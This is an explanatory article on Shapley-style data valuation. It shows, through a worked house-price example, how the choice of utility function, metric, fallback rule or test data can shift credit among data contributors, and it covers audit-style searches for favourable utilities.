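# How a data-valuation scheme can be gamed by choosing which utility function it is scored with

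## How Shapley-style data valuation works

Data valuation assigns a number to each piece of a machine-learning model's training data to reflect how much that piece helped. A piece may be a single datapoint, such as one patient's record, or everything one contributor supplied, such as a hospital's whole archive. The most popular methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns by working together. Its best-known rule, the Shapley value, goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 dissertation. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) was among the first papers to apply it to training data, under the name Data Shapley.

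All of these methods need a utility function, which gives every subset of the data a number for how useful that subset would be on its own. The learning task seldom determines this function completely, so whoever computes the values has to make some choices. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argued that these choices leave enough freedom to make the resulting values arbitrary, and that a dishonest party could, with little effort, use them to shift value towards the contributors it prefers.

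### What people use the values for

The most obvious use of these values is to set payments. Ghorbani and Zou imagine 1,000 patients who each contribute a medical history and a diagnosis. A small neural network learns from these records to predict heart disease, and its performance is measured by its accuracy on a separate set of patients. The question is how much to pay each patient. Diehl and Wilson point to similar proposals for sharing royalties from generated content and distributing revenue from healthcare datasets. In these schemes, the size of each value matters because it determines how much money someone receives.

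Other uses need only the order of the values. An engineer cleaning a dataset can sort the points by value and inspect or delete the lowest. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on three datasets with wrong labels. Working upwards from the least valuable point, they found the mislabelled ones early, and with fewer inspections than a simpler valuation rule required. They also valued patients' records from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, for predicting breast and skin cancer. Accuracy rose when they removed low-value records and retrained, and fell when they removed high-value ones.

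They valued 22 health centres, each as a single contributor. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was noticeably negative, meaning that adding its patients made the model worse on average. They tentatively attributed this to age, which was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the whole population but did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham. Under a payment scheme, a centre in this position would earn nothing, or owe money if the scheme charged for negative values, so it would have good reason to ask how its value was calculated.

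*A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the growing number of applications into pricing, selection, weighting and attribution. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in critical fields such as healthcare.

### The utility function, and a small example

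Call any subset $S$ of the data a coalition. The utility of a coalition is the score of the model that one would get by training on that coalition alone:

$$U(S) = V(\mathcal{A}(S)), \quad \text{or} \quad U = V \circ \mathcal{A}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, which turns a coalition into a trained model, and $V$ is the performance metric, which turns that model into a number. For classification, $V is commonly accuracy on data the model did not see in training (Wang and Jia, 2022, *Data Banzhaf*). With $n$ datapoints there are $2^n$ coalitions, and $U$ must be defined for all of them, including single datapoints and the empty set.

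Suppose contributors A, B and C supply records for a model that predicts house prices. An analyst trains the model on each of the eight coalitions and measures its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and actual prices, on test data. With no data, the model makes a default guess and has an MSE of 100. Lower error is better, so the analyst defines a coalition's utility as 100 minus its MSE.

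| Coalition | Test MSE | Utility (100 − MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0 |
| A | 64 | 36 |
| B | 81 | 19 |
| C | 49 | 51 |
| A, B | 36 | 64 |
| A, C | 25 | 75 |
| B, C | 9 | 91 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 96 |

Together the three contributors remove 96 units of error, but the table doesn't show how much of that reduction to credit to each. A's data cuts the error by 36 alone, but by only 5 when B and C have already contributed. B's data cuts it by 19 alone, but by 40 when added to C's. The change in utility when a contributor joins a coalition is its marginal contribution to that coalition, and each contributor here has four.

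### From marginal contributions to values

A semivalue is a weighted average of a contributor's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on how large the coalition was before the contributor joined. For contributor $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ pieces,

$$\psi_i(U) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big],$$

where the weights are non-negative and satisfy

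$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k} w_k = 1.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of size $k$ that leave $i$ out, so the condition makes the weights on all the marginal contributions add up to one. Other normalisations are also used. For example, Wang and Jia set the same sum to $n$ and divide by $n$ in the formula, which gives identical values. The class predates its use in machine learning. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) proved that, for a fixed, finite set of players, every rule that meets four conditions has this form. The conditions are linearity, symmetry, monotonicity (if adding players never lowers a coalition's utility, nobody's value is negative) and a requirement that, if every player adds a fixed amount to any coalition they join, each player's value is the amount they add.

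Semivalues differ from one another only in their weights. The Shapley value uses

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{k}},$$

which gives every coalition size the same total weight, $1/n$. With three contributors the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each coalition of one, and 1/3 for joining the other two. A's value is therefore

$$\psi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(36) + \tfrac{1}{6}(64-19) + \tfrac{1}{6}(75-51) + \tfrac{1}{3}(96-91) = 25.17.$$

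A more intuitive way to get the same number is to add the contributors one at a time, credit each with the improvement it makes when added, and average each one's credit over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 36 | 28 | 32 |
| A, C, B | 36 | 21 | 39 |
| B, A, C | 45 | 19 | 32 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 19 | 72 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 21 | 51 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 40 | 51 |
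| Average | 25.17 | 24.67 | 46.17 |

Every row adds up to 96, so the averages do too. As shares of the total, A gets 26.2%, B 25.7% and C 48.1%. Splitting a $1 million royalty pool in proportion to these values would give A about $262,000, B $257,000 and C $481,000.

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of influence in voting systems, gives equal weight to every coalition rather than to every coalition size, as the Shapley value does. The leave-one-out value uses only the coalition of all the other items, so it equals the utility of the full dataset minus the utility of the dataset without the item being valued.

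| Rule | Weight $w_k$ | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{k}\big)$ | 25.17 | 24.67 | 46.17 | 96 |
| Banzhaf | $2^{1-n}$ | 27.5 | 27 | 48.5 | 103 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $k = n-1$, otherwise 0 | 5 | 21 | 32 | 58 |

A ranks second under Shapley and Banzhaf but a distant last under leave-one-out, because B and C together make A nearly redundant. The weights also control how much a semivalue depends on utilities that are hard to determine, such as those of very small coalitions. Banzhaf and leave-one-out have some advantages over Shapley in this respect.

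These values can be worked out by hand for three contributors, but 1,000 patients form so many coalitions that the count has more than 300 digits, and each coalition requires training a new model. In practice, people therefore estimate the values. Ghorbani and Zou's method adds the data one piece at a time in a random order, retrains and rescores the model at each step, and averages each piece's improvements over many such orders. Within an order, it stops once the score is close to that of the full dataset and counts the remaining pieces as adding nothing.

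### What the axioms settle

The Shapley value is appealing because a theorem shows that it is the only valuation method that satisfies four axioms. Wang and Jia set out these axioms, which are summarized below.

- *Dummy player.* A contributor that adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition has the value $c$. In particular, one that never changes the utility gets zero.
- *Symmetry.* Two contributors that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
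- *Linearity.* If the utility is a weighted sum of two utilities, each contributor's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.
- *Efficiency.* The values add up to the utility of the full dataset, less the utility of having no data.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four properties. Efficiency singles it out, since every semivalue satisfies the other three. Ghorbani and Zou omit efficiency from their version of the theorem and claim that the remaining properties fix the values up to a constant factor. That claim is too strong, because the Banzhaf value has all the properties they list but isn't a constant multiple of the Shapley value. In the example above, it is about 9% higher for A and B but only 5% higher for C.

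Researchers disagree about whether efficiency should be required at all. Dubey and his co-authors called it a natural requirement for fair division, but dropped it because they wanted to describe a player's prospects in a given role instead. Wang and Jia relay two objections to requiring it in machine learning. A utility such as accuracy is often not directly related to money, so there is no particular reason for the values to add up to it, and many applications use only the ranking. The axiom seems most appropriate for a royalty scheme, which has a fixed sum to divide.

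This debate is about how to divide a given utility, and all four axioms also take $U$ as given. Symmetry guarantees equal values for two contributors that are interchangeable under $U$, but the same two may not be interchangeable under another utility. Linearity relates the values under different utilities but provides no basis for preferring one utility over another. The theorem gives one set of Shapley values for each utility function and leaves the choice of function open.

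*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a field that mostly takes as given what each coalition can obtain and studies only what each player should get. This is reasonable when a coalition's worth is a fact about the world, such as the profit that two firms could make without the third. But the 64 in the utility column for A and B depends on an analyst's choice of what kind of model to train on their data and how to score it.

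Ghorbani and Zou acknowledged this dependence and considered it "reasonable and desirable". If a model is meant to predict the age at which heart disease begins instead of whether it occurs, some patients' records are worth more and others less. This defence is sound, but it covers only changes of utility that follow from a change of task. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, give a case where the task stays the same. Someone trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs and wants to know which images contributed most to its overall performance. Accuracy, precision, recall and several other metrics would all be defensible, and the task does not determine which one to use. The choice is also open in the house-price example, where just taking the square root of each error before computing the reduction puts B ahead of A.

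### Who chooses the utility

The valuator is the party that chooses the utility function and computes the values. In a data market, this could be the marketplace operator, or a buyer who trains the model and pays suppliers according to the result. In a royalty scheme, it would most naturally be the company that built the generative model, or a body acting on its behalf. In a cleaning pipeline, it is the engineer who runs the valuation code, and people whose data falls below the cutoff may never learn that it was valued.

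The valuator decides how to train on each coalition, including a fallback rule for coalitions too small to train a sensible model. It also picks the performance metric and the test data, and usually the semivalue and the sampling procedure. Contributors cannot easily check these choices. If contributor A is told that its share is 26.2%, it cannot reproduce the figure without B's data, C's data and the means to train the model repeatedly. Even then, A could confirm only that the figure follows from the stated utility, which the valuator chose.

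A valuator may well have a stake in the outcome. A marketplace might sell its own data alongside everyone else's, and a hospital that coordinates a consortium might also contribute records to it. Diehl and Wilson distinguish a bad-faith valuator, who looks for the specification that favours chosen datapoints, from a good-faith one, who wants a fair answer. The good-faith valuator still faces the same range of defensible utilities and has no principled guidance for picking one.

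Most research on cheating in data valuation concerns sellers, who change what they submit while the scoring rule stays fixed. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a minimal example in which two providers' data is worth nothing separately and 1 together, so each provider gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them splits its data between two false identities so that all three parts are necessary, each part gets 1/3 and the cheating provider collects 2/3. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this kind of splitting a shell company attack and distinguish it from the older copier attack, in which a seller duplicates existing data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, studied a third method in federated learning, where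 clients train a shared model without giving the central server their raw data. They showed that a client can misreport what it learned from its data while the server is retraining on coalitions, which raised the attacker's Shapley value by 77% and its leave-one-out value by 97% on average. A valuator can instead leave the data alone and change the utility, which Burnat and Davidson explicitly place outside the scope of their results. Defences against sellers can even increase the valuator's power, since the simple remedy for overvaluation, where privacy rules allow it, is for the server to collect everyone's data and do all the retraining itself.

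## Choices of utility that keep the model but change the values

The house-price example involves eight models, but only the one trained on everyone's data will predict real prices. The analyst needs the other seven only to calculate values. Diehl and Wilson start from this difference. They argue that, strictly speaking, the learning task prescribes only one output of the learning algorithm, the model $\mathcal{A}(D)$ trained on the full dataset. What the algorithm should do with less data and how to turn a model's errors into a number are separate questions.

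Diehl and Wilson call a set of utilities that a task leaves open an ambiguity set. They define one for small coalitions, one for rescaled scores and one for the relative weight of different errors. The first two sets include functions that nobody would seriously propose, so the valuator's candidate set, the utilities it could defend, is usually much smaller.

Other researchers often treat the utility as adjustable. *On the Usage of Gaussian Process for Efficient Data Valuation* (2025), for instance, says Data Shapley's utility "can be readily changed according to the use case".

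### Coalitions too small to train on

Diehl and Wilson imagine an analyst who fits a linear regression by ordinary least squares to 1,000 records with 100 input variables. A business uses the model to decide what stock to buy, and the analyst uses Data Shapley to divide the resulting profit. With fewer than 100 records, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, so the utility of a coalition that small is undefined until the analyst adds a fallback rule.

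This affects a substantial part of each value. Shapley weighting puts a tenth of the weight in each record's value on joining coalitions of fewer than 100 records. These coalitions probably account for more than a tenth of the value itself, since models tend to improve fastest when data is scarce.

The analyst could switch to ridge regression for the small coalitions. Ridge penalises large coefficients and so has a unique solution for any number of records, and an analyst who had only 80 records might well have used it. Or the analyst could decide that no model built on so few records could guide purchasing, and give these coalitions the same utility as having no data. Both rules are reasonable, but the analyst must still choose the strength of the penalty or the minimum coalition size. Diehl and Wilson point out that a sensible cutoff depends on the field, since a clinical trial with fewer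 than 50 patients can be informative while a large language model may need thousands of examples to produce anything meaningful.

Their small-data ambiguity set contains every utility that keeps the same metric and agrees with the original algorithm on coalitions of at least $k$ items:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{small}}(k) = \{\,V \circ \mathcal{A}' : \mathcal{A}'(S) = \mathcal{A}(S) \text{ whenever } |S| \ge k\,\}.$$

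A simpler family within it returns an untrained model for every coalition below a cutoff and trains normally above it, so only the cutoff is left to choose.

An analyst can also adopt a fallback rule without noticing. OpenDataVal, an open-source package for running and comparing valuation methods, sets the minimum training set size to 5 by default, as do several of the samplers it uses to estimate marginal contributions. Diehl and Wilson say this default ignores coalitions of fewer than five datapoints, whatever the algorithm or dataset, and they lowered the minimum to 1 for their experiments.

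Lee and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about cheating by sellers, ran into the same gap. They note that assigning random or zero utilities to small coalitions is unprincipled and may distort the valuation significantly. They use a size threshold instead, reasoning that a method that depends on large amounts of data may do little better on a small set than on pure noise, whatever the set contains. That is a good argument for treating small coalitions as untrained, but it doesn't determine where to put the threshold.

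These choices move credit because the semivalue formula adds a coalition's utility $U(S)$ to the value of each member of $S$, with weight $w_{|S|-1}$, and subtracts it from the value of each non-member, with weight $w_{|S|}$. Lowering $U(S)$ therefore takes credit from the members and gives credit to everyone else. Under the Shapley value, the gains and losses cancel exactly because of the efficiency axiom.

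In the house-price example, suppose the analyst decides that one contributor's data is too little to train on, and sets the solo utilities of A, B and C to zero. The utilities of the pairs and the full dataset stay the same. Each contributor's value falls by a third of its own original solo utility and rises by a sixth of each of the others', a net change of half the gap between the average solo utility, 35.33, and its own. C had the highest solo utility, 51, and loses 7.83. B had the lowest, 19, and gains 8.17. A was close to the average and loses 0.33. The new values are 24.83 for A, 32.83 for B and 38.33 for C, so B moves from last place to second, well ahead of A.

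Leaving small coalitions out of the calculation is different from scoring them as untrained. If the analyst drops every marginal contribution that involves a coalition of fewer than two contributors, only the leave-one-out values remain, which are 5 for A, 21 for B and 32 for C. A's share of the total is then 8.6%, compared with 25.9% when single contributors are scored as untrained. "We excluded very small coalitions" could describe either calculation.

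### Rescaling the score

In regression, analysts commonly use the training loss as the basis for the performance metric, on the assumption that a model with a lower loss is more useful. Diehl and Wilson observe that this settles only the order of the models. If $f$ is any strictly increasing function, scoring models by $f(V)$ instead of $V$ puts them in the same order and selects the same winner. Their score-transformation ambiguity set contains all of these alternatives:

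$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{mono}} = \{\, f \circ V \circ \mathcal{A} : f \text{ strictly increasing}\,\}.$$

Some transformations of the utility do not change the shares. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the values the same, because marginal contributions are differences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies every value by that number, so the shares stay the same. For example, the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the true prices in the test data, so on a fixed test set it gives the same shares as the MSE.

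The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the MSE, is another matter. It's at least as respectable a metric, and easier to read, because it is in dollars and not squared dollars. But the square root bends the scale, so that a given reduction in MSE counts for more when the error is already small. To see how this can reverse a ranking, write out the Shapley values of A and B and subtract one from the other. The utilities of C alone, of A and B together, and of all three cancel, leaving

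$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[U(A) - U(B)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[U(AC) - U(BC)\big].$$

The order of A and B thus depends on how useful each is alone and alongside C. A is more useful alone, and B is more useful alongside C. Under the MSE, A leads by 36 − 19 = 17 when each is alone, and B leads by 91 − 75 = 16 when each is alongside C, so A finishes half a unit ahead.

Scoring by RMSE instead of MSE puts B ahead of A. The default guess has an RMSE of 10, so a coalition's utility is now 10 minus its RMSE. This gives 2, 1 and 3 for A, B and C alone, 4 for A and B, 5 for A and C, 7 for B and C, and 8 for all three. A alone scores 1 more than B alone, but B with C scores 2 more than A with C, so B's value is half a unit higher than A's. The coalitions stay in the same order from worst to best, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them change. A drop in MSE from 81 to 64 used to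 be worth slightly more than a drop from 25 to 9, and is now worth half as much as that drop.

The same formula explains why the fallback rule put B so far ahead. Scoring single contributors as untrained removes the comparison that A wins and keeps the one that B wins. An analyst can also combine the two changes.

| Utility | A | B | C | Shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − MSE | 25.17 | 24.67 | 46.17 | 26.2%, 25.7%, 48.1% |
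| 10 − RMSE | 1.83 | 2.33 | 3.83 | 22.9%, 29.2%, 47.9% |
| 100 − MSE, single contributors untrained | 24.83 | 32.83 | 38.33 | 25.9%, 34.2%, 39.9% |
| 10 − RMSE, single contributors untrained | 1.83 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 22.9%, 35.4%, 41.7% |

From a $1 million royalty pool, B would receive about $257,000 under the first utility and $354,000 under the last, even though the model that earns the royalties is the same in all four rows.

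For a larger dataset and any semivalue, the difference between items $i$ and $j$ is

$$\psi_i - \psi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \big(w_{|S|} + w_{|S|+1}\big)\big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S \cup \{j\})\big].$$

Each term compares the two items as additions to the same coalition. An increasing transformation can change the size of a term but not its sign. So if $i$ is at least as good an addition as $j$ to every coalition, no such transformation can put $j$ ahead. In the example, C scores higher than A or B alone, higher than A when added to B (91 to 64), and higher than B when added to A (75 to 64). C therefore ranks first under any increasing transformation of the score, although its share still changes.

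*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* uses this condition to prove that Data Shapley selects the best subset when a dataset is a mixture of clean and bad items. The paper argues that the condition generally holds for such datasets because replacing a mislabelled point with a clean one seldom makes a model worse. If that is right, rescaling the score can't lift mislabelled points above clean ones, and a cleaning pipeline is less exposed to the choice of utility than a payment scheme is.

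The paper also identifies a broader class of utilities, called monotonically transformed modular functions, in which each item has a fixed quality number and a coalition's utility is an increasing function of the sum. An item with a higher number then beats one with a lower number in every comparison. The house-price utility isn't of this kind, because A beats B when each is alone but loses when each is combined with C. Rankings become vulnerable to rescaling when the usefulness of data depends on what other data is present. The Shapley value's averaging over coalitions was meant to handle this dependence.

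### The price of a false alarm

For classification, the usual practice is to train a model on one objective and judge it by another. Training minimises a loss on predicted probabilities, such as cross-entropy, while the evaluation looks at yes-or-no decisions. Any score for these decisions implies a view about how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. Diehl and Wilson represent that view with a metric called net benefit:

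$$\text{NB}(p; S) = \text{TPR}(S) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\text{FPR}(S).$$

TPR is the true positive rate, the fraction of real cases that the model catches, and FPR is the false positive rate, the fraction of healthy people it flags. The number $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how much TPR is needed to offset a given amount of FPR. One percentage point of FPR cancels one percentage point of TPR at $p = 0.5$, and one and a half at $p = 0.6$. The cost-ratio ambiguity set contains the net-benefit utilities for every $p$ in some interval $[a, b]$.

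It's hard to see how anyone could know $p$ precisely. For a cancer test, it depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed tumour, and two competent doctors could easily disagree about whether 0.5 or 0.6 was closer. Yet that choice can determine who gets paid more. By linearity, an item's value under net benefit is its value for TPR minus $p/(1-p)$ times its value for FPR. Suppose one hospital's records are worth 30 points of TPR and 12 of FPR, because training on them makes the model flag more patients, both with and without cancer. Another hospital's are worth 20 and 4. At $p = 0.5$ the first hospital's records are worth 18 and the second's 16, but at $p = 0.6$ the first's are worth 12 and the second's 14. The two are equal when $p/(1-p)$ is 1.25, or $p$ is about 0.56.

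Changing $p$ keeps the model fixed in a weaker sense than rescaling does, because it can change which of two finished classifiers scores higher. The final model stays the same only if the valuator applies the metric after training and doesn't use it to choose between classifiers. Someone who believed false alarms were more harmful would also set the model to flag fewer patients, which would change both rates. Diehl and Wilson hold each coalition's classifier fixed, which isolates the effect of the scoring.

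### Accuracy, F1 and other metrics

Most valuations of classifiers use a standard metric without specifying costs. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) lists accuracy and the F1 score as possible performance measures for the same kind of model. Accuracy is the fraction of correct decisions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the true positive rate), and it doesn't count the healthy people the model correctly leaves unflagged.

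Suppose a test set has 100 patients, 10 of them ill. A model trained on some coalition flags nobody, so its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is zero. When a hospital's records join the coalition, the new model flags 20 patients, 8 of whom are ill, so its accuracy is 86% and its F1 is 0.53. The hospital's marginal contribution is therefore −0.04 under accuracy and +0.53 under F1. An increasing transformation of either metric could not cause this reversal, because it would keep the two models in the same order. An item that is the best addition to every coalition under one metric is not guaranteed any particular rank under the other.

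Tamine and colleagues show what such metrics have in common. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of test cases that are true positives and $\gamma$ the fraction that the model flags. Almost all the usual metrics for binary classification are ratios of linear functions of these two numbers. If $\pi$ is the fraction of test cases that are really positive, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \pi + 2\lambda - \gamma, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2\lambda}{\pi + \gamma}.$$

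Under accuracy, flagging another healthy patient lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the model does. Under F1, the drop depends on how many ill patients the model already catches, and is zero if it catches none. Choosing between accuracy and F1 therefore settles implicitly what $p$ settles explicitly, and a valuator who picks a metric from a menu may not realise they have made that choice. The disagreement also occurs outside contrived cases, since Tamine and colleagues found datasets on which the two metrics gave negatively correlated rankings.

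### Test data and preprocessing

Accuracy and MSE are both averages over test cases. By linearity, an item's value is the average of its values against each test case, so choosing the test set means choosing which cases to average over. A marketplace that wanted to favour a hospital with elderly patients could include more elderly patients in the test data, and it could give a good reason for doing so, such as expecting the model's future users to be old.

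Values can change even when the test cases come from the same population. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) changes only the validation data, the held-out cases that supply the score, by adding a little random noise to their features. The paper values training data for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case according to the most similar training cases and for which fast formulas for the Shapley value exist. On synthetic data and on records of credit card defaults, more noise lowered the average value, pulled the values towards zero and left fewer training points with a positive value. The noise changes which training points are nearest to each validation case and therefore get the credit. The main effect is a narrower range of values near the boundary between the two classes and fewer positive values away from it.

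If noise only shrank all the values by the same factor, payments in proportion to value wouldn't change. The loss of positive values matters more, because a scheme that pays nothing for negative values would leave some contributors unpaid. Shen and colleagues warn that marketplaces may vary or manipulate their validation procedures. They propose a correction that restores the spread of the values and the fraction that are positive, but it uses the values from clean validation data as its reference. A contributor who has seen only one valuation couldn't apply it.

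Preprocessing is harder to classify. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) took nine complete tabular datasets, deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries, and repaired the gaps in 12 ways, including deleting incomplete rows and predicting the missing entries from the others. The values and their order changed with the repair method under all four valuation rules they tried, even for records that had nothing missing. On one dataset, about contraceptive choice, deleting the incomplete columns and predicting the missing entries produced rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

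This is good evidence that preprocessing matters, but weaker evidence that the values can be manipulated without changing the model. Deleting a column also removes information from the final model, so that comparison is between two different models. Sampled Shapley values also vary from run to run, which may account for some of the disagreement. Naggita and LaChance call the changes in rank statistically significant, but a small p-value for a Kendall correlation is evidence that two rankings are related, not that they differ.

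One version of the choice, however, does keep the model. An analyst who fills each missing value with the column's average can compute that average from the full dataset or from each coalition separately. The two procedures are identical when the coalition is the full dataset, so they produce the same final model, but they produce different models for smaller coalitions. Similarly, the analyst can tune settings such as the strength of a penalty once on all the data, or separately for each coalition. Diehl and Wilson name preprocessing and tuning as sources of ambiguity that their three sets don't cover.

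### When the task does determine the utility

Several of these choices arguably belong to the task, in which case Ghorbani and Zou's defence of task-dependent values covers them too. A hospital that wants a model for elderly patients, for example, should test it on elderly patients. Diehl and Wilson accept part of this. When they discuss leave-one-out values, they describe sensitivity to the metric and the test set as intrinsic to the task and unavoidable. On this view, the way to fix an ambiguous utility is to state the task more exactly.

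Tamine and colleagues give a case where this works. A developer fine-tunes a language model to balance helpfulness, meaning how well it follows instructions, against harmlessness, meaning its tendency to refuse unsafe requests or complete them safely. The developer sets the balance explicitly with a weight $\nu$ between 0 and 1:

$$u_\nu = \nu\,u_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\nu)\,u_{\text{harmless}}.$$

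The only sensible metric for judging which training examples contributed most to that balance is the balance itself. Changing $\nu$ afterwards would change the question. Tamine and colleagues still recommend checking how much the ranking depends on $\nu$, because priorities change and a developer who kept only the most valuable examples under the old weight may have to select and retrain again.

Money can also determine the metric. Diehl and Wilson see promise in modelling revenue, so that a coalition's utility is the reward it could actually obtain on its own. Suppose a client will pay $1 million for a house-price model, but only if its MSE is below 20. Of the eight coalitions, only B with C and all three together qualify. The Shapley values are $500,000 each for B and C, and nothing for A. If the client had accepted any model with an MSE below 70, A and C would get $500,000 each and B nothing,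 because adding B's data would never make a failing coalition qualify. These results differ as much as any in this example, but neither is arbitrary, and a contributor could check each against the contract.

The contract is useful because it specifies what any model would earn, including models that nobody built. Most businesses know only the revenue from the model they deployed, which is the utility of the full dataset and just one of the $2^n$ numbers that a valuation needs. They have to derive the rest from estimates of costs and revenues, and Diehl and Wilson note that uncertainty at any stage of this modelling brings the ambiguity back.

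Even a complete payment schedule fixes only the performance metric $V$, not what the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ would do with very little data. Under the contract with a limit of 70, A and C each qualify alone. If the analyst treats a model with only one contributor's data as untrained, neither qualifies alone but every pair still does, so each contributor's value becomes a third of the million. B's payment rises from nothing to about $333,000, though the contract hasn't changed. With the limit of 20, this fallback rule makes no difference because no single contributor qualified anyway.

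The same gap is worse in the language-model case. An explicit weight settles how to score a fine-tuned model, but valuing thousands of individual training examples means scoring models fine-tuned on only a handful of them, and the weight doesn't specify how to do that. The objection is much stronger when a few large contributors, such as hospitals with whole archives, sell to a client with a written payment schedule. Each archive is then big enough to train on alone, so no fallback rule is needed, and the schedule leaves no room to manipulate the score.

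## Searching a finite list of utilities for a favoured group

The house-price analyst can now choose from four utilities: MSE or RMSE, each with or without the fallback rule that treats single contributors as untrained. Suppose the analyst secretly owns contributor B, or has promised A and B a good result. The analyst then needs a number for how well each valuation treats the favoured group, and a way to find the utility that maximises this number.

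### Scoring a valuation for a group

A favourability score $F$ takes a favoured group $P$ and the values $\psi$ that a utility produces, and returns one number. Diehl and Wilson define three such scores, each suited to a common use of data values.

- *Aggregate value* is the sum of the group's values, $F_{\text{agg}} = \sum_{i \in P} \psi_i$. It suits payment schemes.
- *Rank* is an item's position when one sorts all the items by value, counting from the bottom. It suits schemes that credit only the top few items. Diehl and Wilson apply it only to single items, since an average rank has little practical meaning for a group.
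- *Filter survival* is the fraction of the group that remains after someone deletes the lowest-valued fraction $\alpha$ of the dataset. It suits data cleaning.

The best utility for a given contributor can depend on which score the analyst uses to compare utilities. B ranks last under plain MSE, so a filter that deletes the lowest of the three contributors removes it, but B ranks second and survives under each of the other three utilities. An analyst who only needs B to survive can therefore choose RMSE with no fallback rule, the most ordinary-looking of those three. An analyst who wants B to be paid as much as possible has to compare the utilities by aggregate value.

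Aggregate value is misleading when the candidate utilities are in different units, as MSE and RMSE are. With the fallback rule, B's value is 32.83 under MSE and 2.83 under RMSE, so a search on raw totals would choose MSE. But B's share of the total is 34.2% under MSE and 35.4% under RMSE, so that choice would cost B about $12,000 of a $1 million pool. Raw totals also depend on the currency unit, since quoting prices in cents multiplies every MSE value by 10,000 and every RMSE value by 100.

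In their experiments, Diehl and Wilson avoid this by rescaling the aggregate value:

$$F_{\text{payout}} = F_{\text{agg}} \cdot \frac{|D|}{\sum_{i \in D} \psi_i}.$$

The average item then gets 1. Dividing by the number of items gives the group's share of the total, which determines its payment.

For the Shapley value, this rescaling takes almost no extra work. By the efficiency axiom, the values add up to $U(D) - U(\emptyset)$, so the valuator can divide the utility by that amount at the start, and the Shapley values of the rescaled utility are the shares. Any result about aggregate Shapley values therefore holds for shares too. The total of the Banzhaf or leave-one-out values is not fixed in this way, so the valuator has to estimate it along with the values. It can also be close to zero, particularly for leave-one-out, because removing one record from a large dataset often changes nothing.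 Shares are unstable when the total is near zero and have the wrong sign when it is negative.

### The linear search

Diehl and Wilson's procedure for a finite candidate set is a linear search:

1. List the candidate utilities.
2. Compute or estimate every item's semivalue under one candidate.
3. Calculate the favourability score of those values for the group $P$.
4. If the score is the highest so far, keep that utility. Then go back to step 2 with the next candidate.

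This version also keeps the lowest-scoring utility, so an auditor can use the same search to measure how much the choice of utility matters. Only the first step, listing utilities the valuator could defend, requires judgement.

This is the result for every possible favoured group in the house-price example, with shares of the total as the score.

| Utility | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
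|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | **26.2%** | 25.7% | **48.1%** | 51.9% | **74.3%** | 73.8% |
| RMSE | 22.9% | 29.2% | 47.9% | 52.1% | 70.8% | **77.1%** |
| MSE with fallback | 25.9% | 34.2% | 39.9% | **60.1%** | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| RMSE with fallback | 22.9% | **35.4%** | 41.7% | 58.3% | 64.6% | **77.1%** |

An analyst who favours A or C chooses plain MSE. One who favours B chooses RMSE with the fallback rule.

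MSE with the fallback rule gives A and B their highest joint payment, $601,000, although A would receive about $3,000 more under its own best utility and B about $12,000 more under its own. The shares always add up to 100%, so the utility that is best for A and B together is also the worst of the four for C. A marketplace that wanted to hurt one competitor could therefore run the search with everyone else as the favoured group.

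### What it means for a candidate set to be gameable

The analyst can compute every value exactly for three contributors but has to estimate the values by sampling for 1,000 patients, and sampling error could make the wrong utility look best. Diehl and Wilson therefore ask whether a valuator can find the most favourable utility, or one close to it, with little more work than valuing the data already takes. They give one definition for exact values and another for estimates.

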